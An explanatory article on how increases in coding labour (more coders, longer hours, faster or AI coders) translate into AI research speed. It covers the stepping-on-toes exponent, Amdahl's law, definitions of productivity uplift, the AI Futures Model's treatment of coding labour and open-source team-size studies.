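# Serial and parallel coding labour in AI research: how to convert more, longer or faster work into research speed

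## Background: how coding labour enters AI research

Coding labour in AI research is the work of writing, testing and fixing the programs a company uses to train and study its models. People once did all of it, and AI systems now do a large share. Forecasters of AI progress treat coding labour as one input to research, alongside computing power and researchers' judgement, and they need to know how much faster research goes when coding labour increases. That depends on how it increases. Doubling the number of coders adds as much labour on paper as doubling every coder's speed, but the bigger team usually gets less done because its members repeat each other's work, wait for each other and spend time coordinating.

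### The research cycle

AI systems improve when companies use more computing power and when researchers find better software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses "software" to mean nearly everything apart from the hardware: a model's architecture, its training algorithm, the methods for collecting good data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools or act as an agent. Much of this software progress is hard to measure, but researchers can track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

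Researchers make software progress by repeating a cycle many times. Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn more if it trained on its data in a different order. The team decides that the idea is worth testing and chooses a version of the test small enough for its budget. Someone then writes the code, changing the program that feeds in the data, adding measurements and fixing whatever breaks. The experiment runs on the company's chips for hours or weeks. Finally, the team reads the result, judges whether the gain is real and would hold up in a larger model, and picks the next experiment.

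Coding labour covers writing and fixing an experiment's code, and some of the analysis of its results. Running the experiment uses experiment compute, the computing power a company has for research experiments rather than for training its finished models or serving customers. Choosing the experiment and learning from its result take research taste, and a researcher with good taste gets more out of each run. Experiment throughput is the rate at which the organisation completes useful experiments, given its coding labour and experiment compute. A company that increased its coders tenfold without buying more chips would raise its throughput less than tenfold, because many of the new experiments would have to wait for compute.

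By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that entered the company's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's leadership estimates the share at over 90% if it includes scripts and experimental code, which matter a good deal in research. In the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though The Decoder warns that the real gain in productivity is unclear. Some of the extra code may be for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, and those experiments still need chips, and people or models able to interpret them.

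### The research equation

Economists met a version of this problem long before AI companies did, when they asked how much faster an economy's technology would advance with more researchers. Jones and Vollrath, in *Introduction to Economic Growth*, a university textbook, build their answer up from a simple start. If every researcher finds new ideas at a fixed rate, the number of new ideas per year is that rate times the number of researchers. They then let the rate depend on how much people already know, and allow for crowding among the researchers. The result is

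new knowledge per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect present research. Calculus and the laser made later researchers more productive, which raises φ. If people find the obvious ideas first and leave the difficult ones, that lowers φ. When φ is below zero, each researcher finds fewer new ideas as the stock of ideas grows, which Jones and Vollrath call "fishing out".

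The exponent λ (lambda) represents crowding, and the conversion from coders to research speed depends heavily on it. At λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice as much new knowledge in a year. At λ = 0.5, a value chosen here only for easy arithmetic, twice the researchers produce 1.41 times as much, and doubling the output takes four times as many researchers.

Researchers may not notice this loss. Suppose 100 researchers together find 100 new ideas a year, and λ is again 0.5. A 101st researcher who works as well as the rest appears to contribute about one idea a year, but the total rises by only half an idea because the newcomer's work overlaps with what others would have found anyway. In general, an extra researcher adds λ times what the average researcher appears to produce. Jones and Vollrath compare this to a motorway, where each driver slows the others by too little to notice, but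 the delays add up to a traffic jam.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the equation to AI. A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and research effort combines human or AI labour with research compute. The paper calls λ a "parallelization penalty", but this λ can't be used directly to convert more coders into faster coders, because it applies to labour and compute together and the conversion needs an exponent for labour alone. Suppose effort were the square root of labour times compute, and λ were 0.8. With compute fixed, the exponent on labour would be 0.4. Crowding alone would make it 0.8, so most of the apparent penalty would come from limited compute rather than from people getting in each other's way.

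### Where "stepping on toes" comes from

The equation derives from a 1995 article by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the textbook. He was responding to Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which λ and φ both equal 1. With those values, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate. But the number of researchers grew enormously over the twentieth century, while the American economy kept growing at about 1.8% a year. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones says that he argued in the 1995 article that Romer-style predictions do not fit the record of industrialised economies, and that he proposed a modified model that does.

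*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) suggests the name "stepping on toes effect" for the loss from duplicated research, the case of λ below 1. Jones and Vollrath explain the phrase as a play on "standing on shoulders", which economists use when past knowledge helps present research, after Isaac Newton, who credited his success to standing on the shoulders of giants. The abstract of a grant that helped to fund the 1997 paper, listed in the grants database Grantome, uses the phrase more narrowly, for the waste in a patent race.

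*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) describes how researchers can duplicate each other's work by accident or deliberately. Two researchers who are unaware of each other may discover the same improvement to inkjet printing. Two firms may also knowingly race to build a more powerful computer chip, because the winner gets the patent or a head start.

These causes were identified in whole economies and apply only partly to a single AI company. A manager can stop two teams from racing for the same result, so that loss should be smaller within a company, though it should persist between rival companies that keep their methods secret. A company also loses time in ways that Jones and Williams do not list, mainly the hours colleagues spend briefing one another and waiting for each other's work. Forecasters who use the phrase today usually mean all of these losses together, which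 is one reason to be wary of applying a λ measured on national economies to a team of coders.

### Crowding is different from ideas getting harder to find

Output per researcher can also fall when researchers don't hinder one another. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied how many researchers it takes to keep technologies improving at a steady percentage rate. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of their study as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, they found that research effort had grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while the growth it produced per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

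The stepping-on-toes effect arises when people work at the same time. If 18 teams work on today's chip problems, some of them will duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find over time, so even an engineer working alone would have faced a harder problem in 2017 than in 1972. In the equation, λ represents the effect of crowding and φ represents the growing difficulty.

"Harder" also has two senses. Jones and Vollrath give the example of researchers who find 100 new ideas every year. That is 10% growth when the stock of knowledge is 1,000 ideas, but only 5% when it is 2,000. Each idea is as easy to find as before, yet percentage growth is harder to sustain. The percentage sense is the relevant one because people usually measure software progress in doublings. In that sense, ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, whereas in the textbook's fishing-out sense they get harder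 only when φ is below zero.

A simple count of researchers doesn't separate the effect of crowding from that of harder ideas. Chip density kept growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18. If λ is 1, harder ideas explain all of that fall. If λ is 0.5, crowding accounts for a factor of about 4.2 (the square root of 18) and harder ideas for another 4.2. The historical totals fit either explanation, and the two have different implications for a company about to add a thousand AI coders. A company that instead speeds up the coders it already has avoids the crowding loss, but it still faces rising difficulty and reaches the harder problems sooner.

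An example from Forethought shows how much can depend on λ. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of discoveries double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, so the next takes three and the one after that takes four and a half. If λ is 1, two AI researchers write twice as many papers as one, and the doublings speed up, taking 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If λ is 0.5, two researchers write 1.41 papers a month and four write two, so the doublings slow down, taking 2 months, then 2.1, then 2.25, even though ideas are no harder to find than in the first case. In this example, the doublings neither speed up nor slow down when λ is about 0.58.

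### Amdahl's law

The exponent λ treats crowding as a smooth loss that grows with the team. Some limits are more abrupt. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that if part of a job cannot be divided, that part sets a ceiling on what extra processors can do, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If s is the share of the job that cannot be divided, and N workers split the rest evenly,

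speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes one worker ten hours, and one of those hours of work cannot be divided. Nine workers can share the other nine hours of work and finish the whole job in two hours, five times as fast as one worker. Ninety workers need an hour and six minutes. Any number of workers would still need the one indivisible hour, so no team can do the job more than ten times as fast as one worker.

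This is a different shape of penalty from the one in the research equation, as a comparison with λ = 0.5 shows.

| Workers | Speed-up with λ = 0.5 | Speed-up when a tenth of the job cannot be divided |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 |

For small teams, Amdahl's law predicts a larger speedup than a power law with exponent λ. The two nearly agree at 100 workers, so it would be hard to distinguish them using evidence from teams of about that size, but at 10,000 workers they differ by a factor of ten. This difference matters because forecasts of automated research involve very large numbers of workers. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A power law that fits human teams well might greatly overestimate the speedup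 at that scale if even a small share of research has to happen in sequence.

Working faster avoids the ceiling on hiring because it also shortens the indivisible hour. One worker at twenty times normal speed finishes the ten-hour job in half an hour. But if the worker spends the indivisible hour waiting for a machine, it still takes an hour. Suppose an experiment takes ten days from idea to result, with five days for coding and five for running the program and studying the results. Even if coding took no time, the cycle would still take five days.

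Forethought reasonably objects to reading such limits too strictly. When AI takes over some research tasks, people can spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, so the human work also becomes less of a bottleneck. With more time to think, researchers may choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The extra time does much less to shorten a training run that needs three weeks on the chips.

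## Defining serial labour and the three ways to double it

A company can hire more coders, lengthen their hours, speed them up or give them AI, and it often does several of these at once, so a forecaster needs a single unit to add up the effects. Serial labour measures a workforce by how fast a fixed team would have to work to be equally useful. If a company's coders and AI systems are together as useful as its 2020 coders working three times as fast, its serial labour is three times the 2020 level, whatever mix of hiring and technology produced it. Parallel labour is the number of people or AI copies working at the same time at standard speed. The parallel exponent λ converts parallel labour into serial labour.

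### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

Reports of AI's usefulness rarely give a unit. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold "productivity uplift" from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which lists four things "productivity uplift" could mean.

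Serial labour acceleration is the number X at which a company would be indifferent between its present situation and one where all its staff worked X times as fast but had no AI, or nothing better than the AI of 2020. The comparison considers only productivity, not safety. The extra speed applies to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Greenblatt also explains it in terms of hours. At X = 4, employees get four hours of work done in every hour that passes, without burning out.

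For parallel labour acceleration, the company grows its staff by a factor of X instead, again without AI. The newcomers have the same range of skills and knowledge as the present staff, including knowledge of the company, so recruiting and training them doesn't affect the answer. Crowding does affect it, so the same AI gets a higher parallel figure than serial figure. If λ is 0.5, the parallel figure is the square of the serial figure, so an AI as useful as quadrupling everyone's speed is also as useful as having sixteen times the staff.

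Current work acceleration is how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. It can be far higher than serial labour acceleration, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In an analysis of Anthropic's code output, Kwa (2026) reports that colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have had AI diagram every dependency in a project, or redo a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and two hours getting an AI to build a dashboard that would take 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 78 hours, so the current work acceleration is 1.95. But if the dashboard is only as useful as four hours of ordinary work, the week's output was worth 42 hours of ordinary work, and the serial labour acceleration is 1.05.

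The share of work done by AI is harder still to interpret. People spend time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it isn't obvious whose work that is. To convert a share into a gain in labour, one needs a model of what people do with the time they save. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, has a very simple one. AI finishes its tasks so fast that nobody waits for them, people divide themselves among the remaining tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. If f is the share of tasks that AI does, then

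parallel labour acceleration = 1 / (1 − f)

At f = 0.9 this gives 10, but at λ = 0.5 the serial gain is only about 3.2. Greenblatt likewise warns that, depending on the definition, having AI do 90% of the work may be far less useful than a tenfold speedup. The formula also requires f to be a share of the tasks that matter to research, not of lines of code, which include dashboards and other code that nobody would have written by hand.

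A reader commenting on Redwood Research's post called current work acceleration and the share of work relatively useless, since both ignore how AI changes what a company does. The reader also criticised the serial and parallel definitions. People who worked four times as fast without AI would still write less code than people at normal speed with AI, because writing code by hand would still take long compared with their other work, and they would spend the extra capacity on other things. The imaginary company and the real one therefore produce different mixtures of work. Anyone answering the question has to judge which mixture is worth more, so two honest, well-informed employees could give quite different values of X.

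Greenblatt's questions cover all the work done by the whole staff, whereas coding uplift covers only coding. Someone who spends half the week coding, and becomes ten times as fast at it, gets through the same mixture of work in 55% of the time. Their serial coding uplift is tenfold, but their overall serial acceleration is only about 1.8-fold, or somewhat more if they use the spare time well.

### The conversion formula

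For a team of coders of roughly constant skill, the conversion is

serial labour = speed × hours × headcount^λ

Speed is the work one coder completes in an hour, hours are the time each coder works in a calendar month, and headcount is the number of coders. Each is a multiple of its value in a baseline period, so serial labour is 1 at the baseline. Here λ covers only losses from crowding. Limited computing power enters the calculation separately.

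Speed has no exponent because a team that works twice as fast does in one month exactly what it would otherwise have done in two. The team has no new members to coordinate with, so if people spent a fifth of their time briefing one another before, they still do. The same applies to a team that works twice as many hours, if the extra hours are as productive as the old ones, which is often not the case for humans.

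Hiring is not equivalent in this way. The economist Phil Trammell explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, because it can build a second, identical factory. But a second research team that repeated the first team's work would add almost nothing, because two copies of a paper are no more useful than one.

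Hiring also doesn't shorten the indivisible steps in Amdahl's law, whereas extra speed does. Suppose a team of coders takes two weeks to make and test an improvement, so it completes 26 rounds a year. At double speed it completes 52, and each round can build on what the team learned from the last. With double the staff it completes perhaps a few more than 26, though it can try more things in each.

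The value of λ may well depend on the size of the team, although the argument for counting speed in full does not. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary AI companies that differ in their number of employees and in how much working time each employee gets. Their comparison roughly corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose these values by judgement, as a deliberately strong allowance for crowding. At these values, the first (fivefold) increase in staff and the second (fiftyfold) increase each multiply serial labour by about three. Over the whole range, 250 times the staff gives about ten times the serial labour, equivalent to a constant exponent of about 0.42. Anyone who uses a single λ is therefore averaging over some range of team sizes,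 and should state that range.

### If everything ran X times faster

Serial labour is a convenient unit for research because it scales simply. Redwood Research argues that if everyone at an AI company worked X times as fast and the company also had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times as fast. For example, if the extra compute came from chips that ran X times faster, an experiment that used to take a week of staff time and a week of computing would take 1/X of a week of each.

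The argument also gives an upper limit for a company that accelerates its staff and buys no chips. It can't do better than the company that did both, so its research speeds up by at most X. If it multiplies the number of staff by X instead, the limit is X^λ. A company that accelerates only its coders should fall further short of X, because its researchers still take as long as before to choose experiments and think about the results.

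"X times as fast" refers to the rate of research at a given moment. Greenblatt explicitly sets aside the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and describes the quantity that is multiplied by X as research effort per unit of time.

The other weakness is in the computing power. Companies generally get X times the compute by buying X times as many chips, and those chips are no faster than the old ones. Trammell points out that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Greenblatt acknowledges the difference and guesses that it matters little in practice. That seems plausible when X is 2 or 4. It is less plausible for AI coders that work 30 times as fast as people, for whom waiting three weeks for a training run would be like a human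 team waiting 90 weeks.

### Three ways to double serial labour

Take a company with 1,000 coders, and let λ again be 0.5, which is close to the value the AI Futures Project uses.

| Change | Speed | Hours | Coders | Serial labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Everyone works twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Everyone works twice as long | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| The company quadruples its coders | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 2 |
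| The company doubles its coders | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.41 |

Doubling the hours and quadrupling the staff are equally useful here, but the larger team works twice as many hours in total. The disadvantage of hiring grows with the target, because multiplying serial labour by X through hiring alone takes X^(1/λ) times as many coders. At λ = 0.5, tripling serial labour takes 9,000 coders and a tenfold increase takes 100,000.

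These numbers are very sensitive to λ. To double its serial labour, the company would need about 2,700 coders if λ is 0.7 and about 10,000 if λ is 0.3.

The three factors multiply, so if a company's coders become 1.5 times as fast, work 1.2 times as long and double in number, its serial labour is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.41, or about 2.5. A company can also trade one factor for another. Five hundred coders at double speed nominally produce as much work as 1,000 at normal speed, but they supply 1.41 times the serial labour because there are fewer of them to get in each other's way. A company that runs AI coders on its own chips can make this trade to some extent by running fewer copies at a higher speed, but it can't do so at will with human coders.

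### How the AI Futures Model counts coding labour

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a model that converts coding labour into research speed as one step in predicting when AI will automate AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the current version, and Kwa set out the model's equations in a comment after discussing them with some of the authors.

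The model treats coding as a large collection of tasks of varying difficulty. AI can do none of a given task until it reaches a certain level of capability, and from then on it gets steadily more efficient at it. The labour on task i is

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Cᵢ

where Hᵢ is the human labour on the task, Cᵢ is the computing power the company uses to run AI on it, and ηᵢ (eta) is the amount of labour the AI supplies per unit of computing power. For a task that AI can't yet do, ηᵢ is zero. The model distributes people and computing power among the tasks in the most useful way.

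It then combines the tasks into a total for coding labour, L. Simple addition would be misleading, because a brilliant data pipeline is of little use to a team that can't get its training code to run. The model uses a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

L = (average of Gᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) determines how much plenty in one task makes up for scarcity in another. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and plenty makes up for scarcity completely. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the total comes to depend only on the scarcest task, as in METR's simpler model. The AI Futures Project's default is −2, so plenty in one task only slightly offsets scarcity in another.

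Finally, the model converts the total into serial coding labour by raising it to the power λ, which is about 0.5:

serial coding labour = L^λ

Suppose a company's coders spread themselves evenly over all the tasks, with one unit of labour on each. AI then learns to do half the tasks and supplies four units on each. The coders all move to the other half, which now gets two units per task. The ordinary average is 3, but with ρ = −2 the total is 2.53, because it depends more on the tasks with less labour. Serial coding labour is the square root of that total, 1.59. If the AI's labour then doubles to eight units per task, the total rises to 2.74 and serial coding labour only to 1.66. While people still do half the tasks, more AI labour on the automated half adds little to serial coding labour.

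The total L, relative to what the human coders would supply alone, is a parallel measure because it has not yet been raised to the power λ. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says in a footnote that the serial multiplier is roughly the square root of the parallel one. The same footnote gives an expected serial multiplier of about 10 in May 2030 under one author's settings, which implies a parallel multiplier of about 100. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also calls the model's input "parallel coding uplift".

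A later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project defines coding uplift more loosely, as the speedup that AI gives to software engineers. One author puts it at 2x today. The Automated Coder arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. For that point, the update gives an uplift of 20x in a simplified forecast and 32x in the full model's median case. According to the update, the full model derives uplift from its total for coding labour, so the 32x is a parallel figure. The serial equivalent is only about 5.7x, so taking "speedup" literally would overstate the serial gain, also by a factor of about 5.7.

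### When AI speed counts as headcount

The model has no separate term for how fast an AI works. η rises tenfold whether an AI coder becomes ten times as fast at the same running cost or the company can run ten times as many copies for the same money. Either way, the extra labour goes into L, and the model takes the square root of the total, so it discounts extra speed as though it were extra headcount.

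Suppose AI now does all the coding at the company that used to have 1,000 coders, and supplies sixteen times as much labour as they did.

| AI workforce | Serial labour if speed counts in full | Serial labour in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 copies at human speed | 4 | 4 |
| 4,000 copies at 4 times human speed | 8 | 4 |
| 1,000 copies at 16 times human speed | 16 | 4 |

If the argument for counting speed in full holds for AI, the model's figure is too low by a factor of speed^(1 − λ). For copies 30 times as fast as people and λ = 0.5, that factor is about 5.5.

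The real discrepancy is probably smaller. Greenblatt and Lifland note that AI needs fewer chips for the same amount of work when it runs slowly, so a company with enough chips for 16,000 copies at human speed would have too few for 1,000 copies at sixteen times that speed. Fast AI coders also spend time waiting, first for people, while people still do some of the tasks, and then for experiments. The model's own justification is the wait for experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that the model currently assumes experiment compute will be the bottleneck, and that serial speed bottlenecks are something to think about more. If chips do limit research that severely, it matters less whether serial labour is 4 or 16. The square root therefore depends heavily on this assumption, and someone who borrows it without the rest of the model should count AI speed separately.

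Applying one exponent to the total also means assuming that AI copies reduce each other's productivity as much as people do. Kwa questioned this in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He doubted that formulas based on estimates for human researchers would hold for enormous amounts of AI labour. He suggested that superhuman AI researchers might coordinate better and so reduce the penalty, especially with all the former human coders free to help them. He wasn't sure whether this would differ in practice from giving the AIs better research taste. One author agreed that the model should ideally have at least different penalties for AIs and humans.

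Nobody in that exchange proposed a value for the AI penalty, and it isn't certain to be milder. Trammell gives a good reason to expect that it would be, which is that new copies of an AI can start with everything the existing copies know, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding. But he also points out that copies of one model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies that all think of the same experiment will duplicate each other's work more than a varied human team would, however easily they share files.

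With separate penalties, the model would also have to reorder its steps, discounting the human and AI workforces before combining them and then allowing for crowding between them, such as the time people spend reviewing what AI has written. If AI did all the coding, a company that ran 100 times as many AI coders as it used to have people, each at human speed, would have 4 times its old serial labour if λ for AI copies were 0.3, 10 times if it were 0.5, and 25 times if it were 0.7.

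## Setting the penalty for larger human teams

Forecasters base their values of λ on experience with human teams, even when they apply them to AI. Published values range from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that spread reflects real doubt about how badly large teams work, but much of it arises because people use λ to measure different things. In the conversion formula, λ should exclude the effects of people's skill and the supply of computing power, but several published figures include one or both.

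### What a bigger team loses

Duplicated work is a simple kind of loss, but even it has no single λ, because the amount of duplication depends on how many researchers there are for each good idea. Suppose a field has 100 ideas that look equally promising, and each researcher independently picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover 9.6 different ideas on average, a hundred will cover 63, and two hundred will cover 87. Going from 10 to 20 researchers multiplies the number of ideas covered by 1.9, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. Going from 100 to 200 multiplies it by only 1.37, a λ of 0.45, even though the researchers are equally good in both cases.

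A manager can prevent most of that duplication by giving each idea to one person, but then people have to keep each other informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. If each colleague took up 1% of a person's week, each person would spend 9% of the week on communication in a team of 10 and 99% in a team of 100. Total output would peak at about 50 people.

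Companies avoid this by dividing people into groups. Ten teams of ten, with only the team leaders talking across teams, have 450 pairs inside the teams and 45 among the leaders. The total of 495 is a tenth of the 4,950. But a coder may not hear that someone in another team has already fixed the same bug, so some of the duplication comes back.

People also wait for each other's output. Suppose a coder can't start a task until some colleagues have finished theirs, and each colleague independently has a 10% chance of running late. The coder then has a 90% chance of starting on time if there is one such colleague, 59% if there are five, and 35% if there are ten. Larger teams usually cut a project into smaller pieces, so each piece tends to depend on more of the others. A coder who has other work to do while waiting loses less time, though it takes time to get back into the delayed task.

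Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's 1975 book on managing software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, holds that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The usual explanation, given in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), is that larger teams have higher coordination costs. New people also need teaching, and only those who already know the project can teach them.

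Suppose five programmers have one month of work left, and the manager adds five more. Each newcomer needs a month of training, during which they contribute nothing and take up half of one experienced programmer's time. The team does half of the remaining work in that month. All ten then finish the rest in another quarter of a month, so the project ends about a week later than it would have without the newcomers. If six months of work had been left, the enlarged team would have finished in three and three-quarter months. Hiring breaks even when the original team has a month and a half of work left. Brooks's law is about late projects, and it doesn't imply that a larger team produces less in the long run.

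Brooks also proposed a remedy, the "surgical team". *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes it as a team in which a few highly specialised programmers make most of the code changes and everybody else works to keep them productive. Fewer people then need to understand the whole program.

Training new staff takes up a team's time only while the team is growing. Parallel labour acceleration excludes that time by definition, because the extra staff are assumed to know the company already. The exclusion matters because AI companies have grown fast. If a company triples its staff in a year, at least two-thirds of them have been there for less than a year, and output per head will look worse than in a settled team of the same size.

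### Less skilled recruits

Output per head also falls when a company hires its best candidates first and then lowers its standards. The weaker recruits would produce less even if they worked alone, so this fall isn't caused by coordination.

The two effects are easy to confuse. In an estimate of progress in language models, Greenblatt guessed that the number of people working on their capabilities had roughly tripled each year, but that labour adjusted for quality had only doubled because average quality had fallen. He then applied a λ of 0.7, which turns the doubling into a 1.62-fold increase in serial labour. Someone who compared that 1.62 with the tripled headcount would infer a λ of about 0.44 and attribute to crowding a loss that came partly from lower average quality.

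The conversion formula assumes coders of roughly constant skill, so it is cleanest to adjust the headcount for worse recruits before applying λ. AI copies need no such adjustment, since the thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first. A λ fitted to raw human headcounts includes the effect of declining skill, so it understates how much extra copies contribute, even if they coordinate no better than humans.

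### Estimates from whole economies

Economists have estimated the stepping-on-toes effect many times by comparing the resources that go into research with the new knowledge that comes out. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled these estimates in a meta-regression, which averages results across studies and looks for features of the studies that explain why they differ. The average exponent was about 0.2. At that value, doubling the resources raises output by only 15%, and doubling output takes 32 times the resources.

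Estimates vary widely around this average. Sequeira and Neves found higher exponents in studies that measured research resources by labour, and lower ones in studies that used population or looked only at rich countries. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Exponents were higher too in studies with instrumental variables, which economists use partly to correct for badly measured inputs. Such inputs tend to pull an estimated exponent towards zero, so some of the apparent crowding may be measurement error.

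Using a λ of 0.2 for a single AI company would be a mistake even if it were right for an economy. Patent races and secrecy between rivals matter much less inside one company. Extra researchers in a country may also be less skilled, or work in less fruitful fields. And "resources" often means money, which buys equipment as well as people. With a λ of 0.2, 1,000 coders would be only four times as useful as one coder of the same skill, and it is hard to see why any company would employ that many.

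### Falling returns in open-source teams

Software teams are closer to the case at hand, and the best records of them come from open-source projects, whose code is public and written by both volunteers and paid programmers. Each project's history lists every commit (a saved set of changes with an author and a date), so researchers can compare a team's output with its size.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer did this for 58 projects, with more than 30,000 developers and 580,000 commits in total. They counted anyone who had committed in the past 295 days as a team member, because a developer who had been inactive for longer had less than a 10% chance of returning. They measured weekly output in commits and in characters changed. According to Maillart and Sornette, weekly commits per team member scaled as team size to the power −0.75, and characters changed per member as team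 size to the power −0.86. Total output is output per member times team size, so λ is one plus the exponent, which gives 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for characters.

Those values are too low for a company, because much of the decline comes from people who weren't working that week. Output per active developer, counting only those who committed something in a given week, fell much more slowly as the team grew, with powers of −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for characters. Comparing the two pairs of slopes implies that the number of active developers grew only as about the square root of team size, so a project with four times as many members had about twice as many people at work in any one week. A company's coders work every week, unlike volunteers. If output per active developer is the better guide to them, λ is roughly 0.76 by commits and 0.64 by characters.

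The data scatter widely around all these lines. Team size explained 16% of the variation in commits per active developer and 8% of the variation in characters changed, and Scholtes's group concluded that the slopes do not allow robust predictions.

The group called the decline a Ringelmann effect, after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that each person produces less as their group grows. Free-riding could explain some of the decline. But in the projects where productivity fell most steeply, the number of colleagues whose changes each developer had to build on also rose steeply with team size. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019), in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, therefore point to growing coordination overhead as one of the causes.

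### Why another study found rising returns

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, had reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. They divided the history of 164 open-source projects into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of active developers. Output grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied its output by about 2.5. The exponent ranged from slightly below 1 to 3 across projects.

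They offered two explanations. The first is that developers may stimulate one another, since each contribution prompts reviews, corrections and further contributions. The second is purely statistical. A few people write most of the code in open-source projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Maillart and Sornette assume that the chance that a developer contributes more than x commits falls as 1/x^μ. The largest contribution among n developers is then roughly n^(1/μ), the value of x at which n/x^μ equals 1. When μ is below 1, that one contribution makes up a sizeable part of the total, so the total also grows as n^(1/μ). A μ of 0.75 would give the observed power of 4/3.

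That second mechanism has little to do with λ. It describes a project that draws contributors from an unknown pool and sometimes gets lucky, whereas the conversion from parallel to serial labour compares teams with the same mix of skills. It must also have a limit, because nobody can write unlimited code in five days.

Hiring may also not have the effect that Sornette and colleagues measured, because they counted the people active in the same five days as the commits. In the week before a release, more developers turn up and each does more, so the number of people and the number of commits rise together even if neither causes the other. Scholtes's group counted everyone active in the past 295 days, which largely removes this problem but includes people who have since stopped contributing.

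Both sides first blamed their disagreement on the choice of projects. Of the 164 projects that Sornette's group studied, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes's group had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. They also looked for quirks in the two methods and tried removing them.

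| Method | Rising returns among Sornette's projects | Rising returns among Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's method without its filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The disagreement comes mostly from the methods rather than the choice of projects. Each method gives similar answers on both sets of projects, so the rows differ more than the columns. One of the quirks was a filter in Sornette's method, which kept only periods when the slope differed from zero with high statistical significance. A slope near zero rarely passes that test, so the filter excluded the periods with the weakest returns. Removing the filter lowered the average slope by about 15%.

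The quirk in Scholtes's method concerned the start of each project. Developers often write a program privately and then upload it in large pieces when they first publish it, so the record shows a tiny team with an enormous output, and every later, larger team looks unproductive by comparison. Leaving out each project's first 330 days raised the number of projects with rising returns from 29 to 76.

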